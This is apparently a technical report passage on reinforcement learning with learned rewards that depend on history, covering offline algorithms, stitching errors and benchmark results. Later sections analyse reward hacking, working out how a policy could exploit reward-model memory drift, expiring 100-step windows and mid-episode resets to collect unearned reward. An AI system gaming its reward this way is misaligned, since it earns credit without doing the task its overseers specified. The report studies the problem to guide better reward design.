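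$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] .$$

This formula does not require the reward to be Markovian, because $G_t$ is the return that actually followed, not an estimate based on the next state. The proof works because changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities of trajectories but not the reward of any given trajectory. The formula therefore includes the change in the averaged reward, which TD leaves out.

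At the junction, this gradient raises $p$ until it reaches 0.76. Many implementations leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ and count every visit equally. With them, $p$ stops at about 0.72, where the Monte Carlo values of the two actions are equal, and the agent earns 0.51 instead of 0.52. This loss is small compared with the one TD causes for the same agent.

The price is noise. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and a single parameter controls the log-odds of "key". An episode with $k$ trips for the key then contributes

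$$\gamma^k\left(k(1-p) - p\right)$$

to the gradient if $k$ is at least 1, and nothing if $k$ is 0. Half of all episodes open the door immediately and contribute nothing. Another quarter fetch the key once and also contribute nothing, because the credit for "key" and the credit for "door" cancel. The whole signal comes from the remaining quarter, in which the agent makes at least one useless trip. The average contribution is 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Averaging over ten episodes, as Kar and colleagues do for each update, still leaves a standard error of about 0.10. And this is a task that an agent can finish in two steps.

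Their convergence guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. The bound on the average squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the number of episodes $K$, but grows roughly as the episode length to the power 3.5. An episode ten times as long makes the bound about 3,000 times larger.

Kar and colleagues trained a policy together with its own memory on five tasks, including maze navigation, machine repair and a simulated course of medical treatment. Over ten runs per task, this method did better than two others that learn a memory by predicting future observations. Some of the learning curves fluctuated widely, which Kar and colleagues attribute to the high variance of this kind of gradient. The experiments support the theorem's method, but they don't show how well a memoryless policy would do, because the policies they tested had a memory.

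A critic would reduce the noise, but Kar and colleagues leave designing one to future work. In their general setting, the critic would need the entire history as input, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

A learned reward is an easier case because the environment is Markovian and the reward model already computes a memory $m_t$ that summarises the history. A critic that takes $(s_t, m_t)$ as input can therefore use ordinary TD learning without the bias. Sinha and Mahajan give the corresponding gradient formula for critics that receive the full hidden state, but warn that in most reinforcement learning the agent can't observe that state. Here the hidden part is $m_t$, a variable in the reward model's code, so it can be passed to the critic. As with a policy, this adds few inputs if the reward model is a small LSTM and many if it is a transformer.

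If engineers can pass the memory to the critic, they can usually pass it to the policy too. At the junction, giving it to the policy raises the best return from 0.52 to 0.9. Giving the memory only to the critic makes sense when the policy has to run without the reward model, for example on a robot with little computing power.

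## Training on logged data labelled by a history-dependent reward

In offline reinforcement learning, each stored reward depends on the history that preceded it in the log. The new policy reaches the same states through other histories, where the rewards are different, but offline training collects no new data that would reveal the difference. At the junction, even a log of perfect demonstrations can teach a memoryless policy to open the door without the key.

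### The behaviour-averaged reward

The behaviour policy is whatever produced the log: a person, a program with a memory, or a mixture of several policies. Among the logged steps with state $s$ and action $a$, let $d_D(m \mid s,a)$ be the share at which the reward memory was $m$. A learner that sees only states and actions then learns from

$$\bar r_D(s,a) = \sum_m d_D(m \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,m),$$

the behaviour-averaged reward. For a memoryless policy, the share of each memory depended only on the state. Here it depends on the action too, because a demonstrator with a memory can use it to choose.

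Suppose that in every logged episode, the demonstrator at the junction fetches the key and then opens the door, so half the logged steps are "key" and half are "door". A memoryless policy with $p = 0.5$ would produce the same proportions, but its average reward for "door" would be 0.5. The demonstrator's average is 1 because it opens the door only when it has the key.

Every "door" in this log has a reward of 1 and every "key" a reward of 0, so the rewards look like an ordinary function of state and action. A search for conflicting rewards, like Hyde and Santos's, would find none to resolve.

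Kara's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) gives a convergence result like Sinha and Mahajan's, but for critics that compute values as a weighted sum of fixed features. TD evaluation converges to an approximate solution of the averaged problem if the long-run averages of the data converge. Q-learning may not converge unless it divides the states and actions into cells and keeps one value per cell. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) writes the Q-learning update as the usual term plus an offset caused by the missing history.

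Kara assumes that the behaviour policy chooses its actions from the current state alone. The demonstrator at the junction doesn't choose them this way, but its averages are simple enough to calculate directly.

### The junction, learned from a log

Q-learning on the demonstrator's log gives

$$Q(\text{door}) = 1, \qquad Q(\text{key}) = 0.9 \times \max\left(Q(\text{door}), Q(\text{key})\right) = 0.9 .$$

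The resulting policy goes straight to the door and earns 0. A memoryless policy that imitates the logged proportions chooses each action half the time and earns 0.41, compared with the demonstrator's 0.9.

Monte Carlo estimates don't correct the ranking of the two actions when the agent learns from the log, although they do when it gathers its own data. In the log, the return after "door" is always 1 and the return after "key" is always 0.9, so Monte Carlo gives the same values as Q-learning. These values are correct for the demonstrator, but the value of "door" comes from states where the demonstrator already had the key, and the value of "key" comes from states where it didn't.

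The size of the error has a simple form. If "door" always paid 1, a policy that chooses "key" with probability $p$ would earn $(1-p)/(1-0.9p)$. It really earns $0.9p$ times that, so the log overstates its return by

$$\frac{1-p}{1-0.9p}\,(1 - 0.9p) = 1-p ,$$

which is the probability of opening the door on the first visit. The overestimate is therefore largest for the policy that Q-learning prefers, with a predicted return of 1 and an actual return of 0.

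Offline algorithms have safeguards against a related problem. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, explain that a learner can badly overestimate the value of actions missing from the log, so earlier methods either keep the policy close to the logged actions or lower the estimated values of unfamiliar ones. At the junction, both actions are familiar because each makes up half the data. The log has no examples of choosing "door" without the key, and the learner's input doesn't distinguish that case from choosing "door" with the key.

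### More data

A million more demonstrations would contain the same two transitions and lead to the same values. A more varied log doesn't help Q-learning either. Episodes that open the door without the key lower the averaged reward for "door", but the value of "key" is still only 0.9 times the value of "door", as it was when the agent gathered its own data.

Importance sampling avoids the mismatch by weighting whole trajectories, which keeps every reward with its history. It multiplies each logged return by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. The demonstrator always produces "key, door", and the new policy does so with probability $p(1-p)$, so the estimated return is $0.9p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. This value of $p$ is too low because the log has no episodes with extra trips for the key, but the policy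 still earns 0.41. In long episodes the ratio is a product of hundreds of factors, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

Adding the bit to every stored transition lets imitation earn the full 0.9, because at the junction the log then contains only the action "key" when the agent lacks the key and only "door" when it has it. Ordinary Q-learning still has to estimate the value of choosing "door" without the key, and the log has no examples of that.

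A learner that has to infer what to remember needs a more informative log. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes the method of Cipollone and colleagues (2023), the first offline method with efficiency guarantees for environments whose behaviour depends on history. The amount of data it needs depends on how well different histories can be distinguished in the log, and the guarantee assumes that this distinguishability is above zero.

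Engineers can also get information by running the learned reward model on histories that never occurred. At the junction, they could use it to score "door" at the start of an episode and add the result to the log as a new transition, since the reward memory doesn't affect what the environment does next. The score is useful only if the reward model is accurate for such histories, and people may never have judged a clip that contained one.

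### Implicit Q-Learning step by step

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), the algorithm that Kim and colleagues paired with their transformer reward, falls between imitation and Q-learning. It never evaluates an action outside the log. In its standard form, it trains three networks, and the only state each receives is the current one.

1. The state value $V(s)$ is an expectile of the values of the actions logged in that state. The $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $X$ is the number $v$ that minimises the expected value of $|\tau - \mathbf{1}(X < v)|\,(X-v)^2$. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is the mean. At $\tau = 0.7$, values above $v$ count 7/3 times as much as values below it, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the maximum.
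2. The action value $Q(s,a)$ minimises the ordinary squared error from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state.
3. The policy imitates the log, but gives each logged action the weight $\exp\left(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\right)$. The difference in brackets is the action's advantage. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours actions with a high advantage.

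Kostrikov and colleagues use two separate value functions because taking an expectile of the targets directly would make an action look good if it once happened to lead to a good state. The squared error in the second step averages over such chance events, so the expectile is taken only over the choice of action. With a history-dependent reward, the squared error also averages over histories. IQL therefore learns from $\bar r_D$ and treats having the key as a matter of chance.

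For their simulated locomotion tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues set $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 3$. Five years later, *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still gives 0.7 as the typical expectile. With these settings, the demonstrator's log at the junction gives $Q(\text{door}) = 1$ and $Q(\text{key}) = 0.9V$. Both actions are equally common, so the expectile satisfies

$$0.7\,(1 - V) = 0.3\,(V - 0.9V), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{0.7}{0.73} \approx 0.959 .$$

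The value of "key" is then about 0.863. The advantages are +0.041 for "door" and −0.096 for "key", which gives weights of 1.13 and 0.75. The policy chooses "key" with probability $0.75/(0.75+1.13) \approx 0.40$ and earns about 0.34.

For AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, they use $\tau = 0.9$ and $\beta = 10$. These settings make the junction policy worse:

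| Learner | Probability of "key" | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| IQL, locomotion settings | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| IQL, AntMaze settings | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Q-learning | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0$, IQL is plain imitation. Raising $\beta$ normally improves on the demonstrator by favouring the better logged actions, but here it favours "door" and lowers the return. The expectile $\tau$ matters less. Even with $\tau$ close to 1, at $\beta = 3$ the policy would choose "key" only 43 per cent of the time.

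The scale of the rewards matters as much as $\beta$, because doubling every reward doubles every advantage. Kostrikov and colleagues divide their locomotion rewards by the difference between the best and worst returns in the log. They don't subtract a return first, which supports the suspicion that the subtraction in Kim and colleagues' formula is a misprint. The junction calculation leaves the rewards unscaled because all its logged returns are equal, which would make the divisor 0.

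### Joining parts of different trajectories

TD learning can produce a policy better than any logged trajectory by joining the start of one to the end of another, which is called stitching. If two trajectories pass through the same state, TD learning uses that state's value to pass information from the better ending back to both beginnings. Stitching is sound with an ordinary reward because the rewards after the shared state don't depend on how the agent got there.

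Kostrikov and colleagues' results show how useful this can be. Most of the AntMaze logs contain few or no near-optimal trajectories. Using the tasks' own rewards, IQL scored a total of 378 over six AntMaze tasks, where 100 per task roughly matches an expert. A method that takes only one improvement step from the behaviour policy scored 125, and plain imitation scored 100. On nine locomotion logs, many of which contain good trajectories, the one-step method scored 685 and IQL scored 692.

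With a history-dependent reward, a joined path can carry rewards that its own history wouldn't earn. Suppose an agent starts outside a building and can reach the hall by a detour, which picks up a key, or by a shortcut, which pays 0.2. In the hall it can open a door, which pays 1 if it has the key and 0 otherwise, or leave, which pays 0. The log holds two trajectories:

- Detour, then door, with rewards of 0 and 1.
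- Shortcut, then leave, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.

At $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning values the hall at 1, the detour at 0.9 and the shortcut at $0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$. It therefore chooses the shortcut and then the door, for a true return of 0.2. Unlike at the junction, the agent doesn't need memory to act well here. A memoryless policy that takes the detour and opens the door earns 0.9, and imitating the logged trajectory with the higher return would produce this policy. Giving the critic the step number wouldn't help, because both routes reach the hall at the same step.

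How long the error lasts after a join depends on the reward model. With the Preference Transformer's 100-step window, the stored rewards can be wrong for up to 99 steps after the join. Later rewards depend only on steps from the second trajectory, so they are correct unless the path has switched trajectories again. With an LSTM, the error can last until the end of the episode.

Kim and colleagues used transformer rewards with IQL in AntMaze, among other domains, so mismatches of this kind could occur there. Whether they matter depends on how strongly the learned reward responds to older steps.

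### Reward error and history mismatch

Stitching can also go wrong when the reward doesn't depend on history. Tu and colleagues give an example in which an agent starts in state 1 or 2, moves to 3 or 4, and ends in 5 or 6. The log contains the paths 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6. The best path from state 1 is 1–3–5, but the reward model assigns the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 instead of 2, so the stitched path 1–4–5 looks better and TD learning selects it.

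A more accurate reward model would fix this example but not the one with the hall, where every stored reward is already correct for the trajectory that contains it. A log can have both problems, and when a policy takes a bad joined path, the path alone isn't enough to tell which problem caused it.

Tu and colleagues' remedy, called DTR, combines value learning with a Decision Transformer. A Decision Transformer is a policy that takes a sequence of recent steps and a target for the remaining return, and learns to imitate the logged actions that led to such returns. Such a policy tends to stay close to complete trajectories in the log. DTR starts training with imitation alone and gradually gives more weight to a critic, which allows more stitching. It also rescales the output of each of three reward models separately, then averages the results.

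DTR averaged 82.9 on nine locomotion logs with human preferences. The Decision Transformer alone scored 67.5 and IQL with learned rewards scored 73.3, although the IQL figure comes from another group's benchmark. A version of DTR with a fixed weight on the critic and no separate rescaling scored 78.3. Letting the weight grow raised this to 80.3, and adding the rescaling instead raised it to 79.6.

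The low score of the Decision Transformer alone suggests that stitching does more good than harm on these tasks. The rescaling results are consistent with the remaining problems coming from errors in the reward. Separate rescaling helped with learned rewards but clearly hurt when Tu and colleagues used the true ones. But it did little for IQL, raising its average only from 73.3 to 74.2.

DTR's reward models take only the current state and action as input, so none of this measures history mismatch. Its policy, however, receives up to 20 recent steps. A policy with that input could solve the junction, so DTR might also help with history-dependent rewards. But the gain could come from the policy's memory as much as from DTR's conservative treatment of joined paths.

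Tu and colleagues tried a Preference Transformer reward, which led to lower and less stable scores than a reward model without memory. They plotted both rewards for a 712-step episode in which a simulated hopper jumps and finally falls. The memoryless reward changed with the jumps, landings and fall, but the transformer's reward barely responded to them and, for the first 600 steps, repeated a pattern every 200 steps.

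Their explanation concerns the labelling. A transformer fitted to the 200-step clips that people judged has to process position codes it wasn't trained on when it labels a longer episode in one pass. Cutting the episode into 200-step pieces avoids that but resets the reward model's memory at every cut, so two similar jumps can receive different rewards because they fall at different positions in a piece. The reward then depends on history because of the labelling, not because of anything people care about, and giving the policy a memory wouldn't make it more useful. A sliding window, like Kim and colleagues', avoids the repeated resets.

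### Averaging over what comes next

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward model that depends on future steps rather than past ones. The model scores a state and action given the next $k$ steps, usually five, because people may judge an action by its outcome. The method then averages out this dependence before training the policy.

The method has three stages. A network first learns from the unlabelled log to compress the next few steps into a short code, and to predict which codes are likely after a given state and action. The reward model then learns from human comparisons, with the code $z$ of what actually followed as an extra input. To label the log, the method draws 20 likely codes for each state and action and stores the average:

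$$r(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} r(s,a,z_i) .$$

The stored reward depends only on the state and action, so a memoryless policy can use it without any reward conflicts.

In a gambling example, a risky action leads to a good state 10 per cent of the time and to a bad one otherwise, while a safe action leads to a neutral state and is better on average. The true rewards decide the comparisons, which happen to include more wins than losses. An ordinary reward model without memory gave the risky action the higher reward in almost half of 500 runs, although it predicted all the comparisons correctly in every run. Hindsight Preference Learning consistently gave the safe action the higher reward, because it averages over the unlabelled log, where losses are far more common.

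With IQL as the learning algorithm, the method also did better than an ordinary reward model on most benchmark tasks. For example, it scored 70.9 against 14.1 on a task where a simulated hand turns a pen. It did slightly worse on one walking task, scoring 64.1 against 69.5. Scores generally improved as the method looked further ahead, up to a point, and then fluctuated or fell.

Doing the same for past steps would add little, because IQL's squared error already averages a backward-looking reward over the logged histories, which gives $\bar r_D$. Storing that average would make training less noisy but would not change the values.

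Averaging over the future also ties the reward to the behaviour policy, since what follows an action depends on what the agent does next. This is harmless in the gambling example, where chance decides the outcome, but not at the junction. There, a forward-looking reward can score every episode correctly by giving "key" a reward of 1 if "door" comes next and 0 otherwise, and always giving "door" 0. In the demonstrator's log, "door" always follows "key", so the stored rewards are 1 for "key" and 0 for "door". The policy that Q-learning learns from them always chooses "key" and earns 0. IQL with the locomotion settings chooses "key" more than 99.9 per cent of the time and earns about 0.003.

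## Reward earned through errors in the reward model's memory

In the examples so far, the reward memory has always matched the events, so at the junction the bit is 1 exactly when the agent has the key. But a learned memory $\hat m$ can differ from the correct memory $m$, and the agent then receives $R(s,a,\hat m)$ instead of $R(s,a,m)$, even if the function $R$ is perfect. If the memory records a key that the agent never fetched, the agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the door, and a policy that often makes this happen gets a high return without doing the task.

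### Drift in the Key task

Early and colleagues found such an error in their Key task, where the agent has to collect a key before the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 per step. They ran their most accurate reward model for the task on four handwritten trajectories. In three of them, the LSTM's hidden state moved as it should. It jumped to a new region when the agent collected the key, and it occupied a separate region when the agent was in the treasure zone without the key.

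In the fourth trajectory, the agent entered the treasure zone without the key and stayed until the end of the episode. The reward model's hidden state began in the correct region but drifted into the region for agents that have the key, where the model gives the reward.

Early and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the problem. They generated random trajectories and kept 5,000, with quotas for three kinds: no key, key but no treasure, and treasure after the key. They had no quota for trajectories that reach the treasure without the key, so very few can have stayed there long. A long stay in the treasure zone therefore nearly always meant that the agent had the key. They say a fourth quota, for trajectories that reach the treasure without the key, might have reduced the problem.

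This type of model had the lowest average step-reward error on the task. The average did not reveal the failure because the test trajectories came from the same process as the training data and so rarely included the case that fails.

A small recurrence, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen gradually. Let the memory run from 0 (no key) to 1 (key), and suppose each step in the treasure zone moves it 5 per cent of the remaining way to 1:

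$$\hat m_{t+1} = \hat m_t + 0.05\,(1 - \hat m_t) .$$

The memory rises from 0 to 0.05 after one step, 0.40 after ten and 0.92 after fifty, so a short visit barely changes the reward. A correct memory could settle at either of two values in the treasure zone, one for having the key and one for not having it. This memory can settle only at the value for having the key, and it does so whenever the agent stays long enough.

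The fourth trajectory was a probe. Early and colleagues don't report that any trained agent learned to wait for the drift.

Reward models that estimate a robot's progress can drift in a similar way. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare images from before and after a movement and predict how much of the remaining task the movement completed. Accumulating these predictions gives a running estimate of progress between 0 and 1. This estimate acts as the reward model's memory, and its errors build up over long trajectories. The researchers therefore average it with two other estimates, one made by comparing the current images directly with the start and the other by comparing them directly with the goal.

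On three real-world tasks, robots trained with the averaged estimate succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent for the running estimate alone. But drift can't be the only problem, because the other two estimates don't accumulate anything and each did worse by itself (65.7 and 62.5 per cent).

Tan and colleagues also describe an optional update that gives new evidence a low weight $w$ when the start-based and goal-based estimates disagree. If the model predicts no change, each step multiplies an old error by $1 - w/2$. The error halves at each step when $w = 1$ and stays the same when $w = 0$, so in an unfamiliar scene this safeguard can preserve an existing error as well as prevent a new one.

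### A first visit that pays ten times

A transformer with a fixed window doesn't drift like this, but it loses old steps completely. In a constructed example with the 100-step window that Kim and colleagues used, suppose the first visit to a certain place should earn a reward of 1 and later visits should earn nothing. The reward at step $t$ depends on steps $t-99$ to $t$, so a visit at step $t-100$ no longer counts. An agent that visits at steps 1, 101, 201, ..., 901 collects the reward ten times in a 1,000-step episode.

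If the policy returns one step too early each time, at intervals of 99 steps, every window still contains the previous visit, so only the first visit is rewarded. Even an unrewarded visit delays the next reward. Discounting also limits the gain. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the ten rewards are worth 1.58 at the start of the episode, compared with 1 for the single correct reward.

More comparisons of 100-step clips wouldn't correct the error, because a judge who sees only steps 101 to 200 can't tell that the agent has been to the place before.

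*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone does not keep accumulating, whereas a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes. But the bonus stays one-time only if the reward model's memory records that it has already been given. If that memory is a 100-step window, the agent can collect the bonus every 100 steps.

Real robot tasks have the right structure for such errors. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot picking and placing several objects. Its first and second picks look almost the same, and a short window may not show how many objects it has already placed. They list reliable long-horizon memory among the things current progress models still lack.

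### Resets and differences of predictions

Errors also arise when the reward model's memory and the environment don't restart together. If a program cuts a long episode into pieces and clears the memory at each cut, the agent can earn the reward for a first visit once per piece. With five pieces of 200 steps, the agent in the constructed example can earn it five times. This takes much less precise timing than with a sliding window, since the agent can visit at any point in each piece.

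Some designs, such as Early and colleagues' oldest LSTM design, compute each reward as the change in predicted return from one step to the next. These rewards look safer at first because, without discounting, they add up to the last prediction. If a memory error raises the prediction by 3 and a later step corrects it, the agent gains 3 and then loses 3.

The agent keeps the reward of 3 if the episode ends before the correction. A reset in the middle of an episode has the same effect, because it clears the prediction without subtracting the drop from the reward. If the error recurs in each of five pieces of the episode, the agent collects 15.

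Discounting also weakens the cancellation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that gains 3 now and loses 3 a hundred steps later has a net discounted return of about 1.9. The individual differences can also be far from the true rewards. In the Timer task, where every true reward is −1, 0 or 1, their mean squared error averaged 101.8, though it varied greatly between models. A design that outputs step rewards directly had an error of 0.263.

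Tan and colleagues show that discounted differences in estimated progress reward an agent for staying in states where the estimate is high. Finishing the task would raise the estimate further, so this matters mainly when finishing is risky. Suppose the estimate is 0.9, and the last movement either completes the task, raising the estimate to 1, or drops the object for good, lowering it to 0.3. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, while trying gives 0.1 or −0.6, so trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 86 per cent of the time. When Tan and colleagues removed their correction for this problem, success fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent, and the robots stopped once they reached states that were good enough.

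Their correction is potential-based shaping, a standard form in which the extra reward is $\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$, where $\Phi_t$ is the progress estimate at step $t$. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the discounted sum over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\right) = \gamma^T\Phi_T - \Phi_0 .$$

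When the shaping rewards in an episode are added up, the estimates between the first and the last cancel. This holds for every trajectory and therefore also for memoryless policies. The algebra doesn't depend on where the estimates come from, so it also covers estimates from a faulty memory, provided that every episode starts with the same estimate and the program sets the last one to 0. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that individual moves around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards.

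Tan and colleagues' full reward has another part that doesn't cancel. To avoid needing a person to watch the robot, they give a reward of 1 when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the estimate drifts from 0.90 to 0.95 while the robot does nothing, the robot receives the reward for completing the task.

### What a policy has to know to exploit an error

A policy without memory can learn to wait in the treasure zone because it needs to know only its current position to do so. Waiting there is also correct for an agent that has the key, which makes the habit easy to learn.

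TD learning can favour this habit even when it yields less reward than the proper route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts 100 steps. The treasure zone is 5 steps away directly and 12 steps away by way of the key, and without the key the hidden state takes 20 steps to drift. Going straight to the zone yields $100 - 5 - 20 = 75$, and fetching the key first yields $100 - 12 = 88$. A critic that receives only the position gives the zone the same value with and without the key, so fetching the key looks like a seven-step delay. A policy that stops fetching the key at the junction receives nothing at the door, but here it still receives 75 from the zone, so the habit is stable.

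To earn another reward from the sliding window, the agent has to leave the place and return at least 100 steps later, but the current state doesn't show how long it has been away. A time-dependent policy can use the step number to collect all ten rewards. A memoryless policy can't count steps, but sometimes the layout of the environment brings the agent back after a long enough gap. On a circular track that takes 120 steps to go round, an agent that keeps moving passes the place at steps 1, 121, 241 and so on, and collects nine rewards. On a 60-step track, it collects only the first reward because it always returns too soon to earn another.

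Randomness can partly replace a clock. Suppose the agent can reach the place in one step from anywhere, and at each step it goes there (or stays there) with probability $v$. A visit pays if none of the previous 99 steps was a visit, so the expected total over 1,000 steps is

$$1 - (1-v)^{100} + 900\,v\,(1-v)^{99} .$$

The part before the last term covers the first 100 steps. The total peaks at about 4, when $v$ is about 0.011. This peak is less than half of what perfect timing earns, but still four times the correct reward.

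TD learning would probably miss this policy. Its critic assigns a positive average reward to visiting the place and none to staying away, so the actor keeps raising $v$ until the agent is nearly always there and only its first visit earns reward. The same fault that ruins the policy at the junction prevents the exploit here. Policy gradients computed from whole returns don't have this fault, so they could find the exploit, especially if the agent rarely visits the place at first.

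Some exploits would require the agent to count. For example, an LSTM might wrongly register a key as collected after exactly three passes through a zone, then stop registering it after a fourth. Even an agent with a memory may be unable to exploit this, since *Beyond Sliding Windows* notes that a compressed memory can lose visit counts and the order of events.

Giving the policy the reward model's memory fixes most of the problems in earlier sections, but it makes timed exploits easier. A policy that receives the whole 100-step window can see when its last visit drops out and return immediately. One that receives the LSTM's hidden state can learn which movements push that state towards the region where the model rewards the treasure. A memoryless policy can do neither, although it can still fall into the waiting habit.

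### Cases seen in trained policies

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a memoryless policy learning to exploit memory drift, an expired window or a reset. Reward hacking is much better documented in language and multimodal models, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys that work.

The policies in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments are close to the ones this report covers. They trained memoryless agents with a limited view on two small grid tasks, each with a wall or a line of lava to cross before the goal. In one condition, the agents got a bonus whenever they reduced their straight-line distance to the goal, but no penalty for increasing it. None of the 20 runs learned the task. The agents moved in loops, and in episodes that ran out of time they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, while the task itself pays at most 1 for reaching the goal.

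When the same distances were added to the reward as potential-based shaping, 17 of 20 runs learned to reach the goal at least some of the time. The bonus was a hand-written formula, so memory drift played no part. Still, the result shows that a memoryless policy can learn a loop that earns reward, presumably because its view changes enough along the loop to indicate the next move.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on learned reward models that use video. One such model, Robometer, scores eight frames from a robot's attempt, while the policy chooses its movements from current observations. After training with Robometer to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, the policy succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised the success rate without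 a clear change in wrong-drawer failures. On a physical robot arm, these failures rose from 8.3 per cent of trials to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer. However, the reward model's mistake was about which drawer the instruction meant, not about anything that had happened earlier.

Luo and colleagues' explanation may still carry over to memory errors. If training keeps a policy fairly close to its initial behaviour, a type of failure becomes more common when its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. This rule gave the right prediction in all nine of their main studies. By the same reasoning, drift should matter most when the initial policy already sometimes waits in the wrong place. Unless the environment produced them, repeated visits at least 100 steps apart would be rare in the initial attempts, so training would have little to amplify. Luo and colleagues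 caution, though, that full fine-tuning also creates behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

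## Published results with recurrent and transformer rewards

Most of the experimental evidence comes from two papers. Early and colleagues trained agents with and without the reward memory, but the agents without it learned from the true reward. Kim and colleagues trained memoryless agents on learned rewards, but tested a policy with history only in a very limited form. Later papers mostly test whether a reward without memory does as well on the same benchmarks.

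### Agents with and without the reward memory

Early and colleagues used five tasks: Timer, Moving, Key, Charger, and the lunar lander. In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge. In Timer and Moving, the memory only tracks elapsed time. In Key and Charger, it records where the agent has been, and in the lander task it records how long the craft has spent on the pad.

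They trained ten agents per task on the true reward and its true memory, and ten more on the true reward alone. They also trained one agent for each fitted copy of their LSTM reward models, giving it the LSTM's hidden state. Training lasted 400 episodes on the navigation tasks and 800 on the lander. They used the true reward to compute every agent's final score.

Among the agents with learned rewards, those trained on the LSTM with the direct connection came closest to the agents that had the true reward and memory. Agents that had the true reward but not the memory performed poorly, which errors in a reward model can't explain. The result doesn't show whether the cause was the limits of a memoryless policy or the way Deep Q-Networks and Soft Actor-Critic learn values.

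The task definitions make it possible to estimate those limits. In Timer, an agent that enters the treasure zone after $k$ steps and stays there earns $k$ if $k$ is at most 50, and $100-k$ otherwise, so the maximum is 50. An agent that goes straight to the zone earns only as many points as the number of steps it takes to get there. One that waits beside the zone, with a 2.5 per cent chance of entering at each step, earns about 20 on average. A Deep Q-Network can't learn this policy because, apart from exploratory moves, it always picks the action with the highest value.

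In Moving, the zone slides back and forth at 0.02 per step across a space one unit wide. An agent that stands still in a good place is inside the zone for about 30 of the 100 steps, while one that follows the zone can stay inside nearly all the time. In Charger, if the trip between the zones takes five steps, the best plan is to charge for 47 or 48 steps and then leave. A memoryless agent can't count these steps, although it could use up some of them by taking a winding path through the charging zone.

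In the Key task, by contrast, a memoryless policy can do almost as well as one with memory. The treasure zone lies directly above the key zone. The agent can head for the key zone from elsewhere, move up whenever it is in the key zone or the strip between the two zones, and stay in the treasure zone once it arrives. It will then nearly always have the key when it reaches the treasure. If noise pushes it out of the strip, it goes back through the key zone, which only makes its route longer.

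So if the agents without memory also did poorly on Key, the more likely cause is value learning, which can't assign the treasure zone different values with and without the key. The replay buffer probably made this worse. It could hold 50,000 steps and training took 40,000, so the agent never discarded its early, random episodes, in which it could easily reach the treasure without the key.

Early and colleagues also fitted a reward model without memory. On Key, its squared error in predicting returns was 7.764, compared with 0.391 for the LSTM with the direct connection. They didn't train agents on the model without memory, so the experiments don't show how much memory in the learned reward improves an agent's behaviour.

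### A learned reward that beat the true one

In Timer and the lander task, agents trained on the LSTM with the direct connection did better than agents with the true reward and the true memory. For the lander, Early and colleagues split the return into parts to see where the advantage came from. With all three LSTM designs, the agents eventually earned the maximum of 49 for time on the pad. But they reliably learned to hover, which earned them around 200 points, only with the design that had the direct connection. With the other two, they almost never earned points for hovering.

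One possible explanation is that the learned hidden state is easier for a policy to use than a plain count of steps. Another is the learned reward itself, which differs from the true one in helpful ways. It is higher in the upper half of the hovering zone, where a craft is less likely to drop out of the bottom, and slightly negative near the edges of the screen, where the episode ends. It also gives some reward on the way up from the pad. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by training one agent on the true reward with the learned memory and another on the learned reward with the true memory.

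The lander result also comes from favourable conditions. The reward models learned from trajectories of agents trained on the true reward. The evaluation focused on the better half of ten reward models because many of the others got stuck during fitting. Still, the result shows that a learned reward with memory can help for reasons unrelated to memory, which matters for the Preference Transformer (PT).

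### Transformer rewards and memoryless policies

Kim and colleagues collected human comparisons for twelve logs: four of an ant in a maze (AntMaze), four of walking and hopping robots, and four of a robot arm. The judges were the authors themselves, who made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per log. For each log, they fitted a reward model without memory, an LSTM and a PT to the same comparisons, then trained Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) on each reward. The policy and value functions saw only the current state in every case. The averages over eight runs per log were:

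| Reward | AntMaze | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward | 58.79 | 84.37 | 78.56 |
| Learned, no memory | 20.16 | 62.43 | 72.81 |
| Learned, LSTM | 24.29 | 70.98 | 68.69 |
| Learned, PT | 49.35 | 83.72 | 74.66 |

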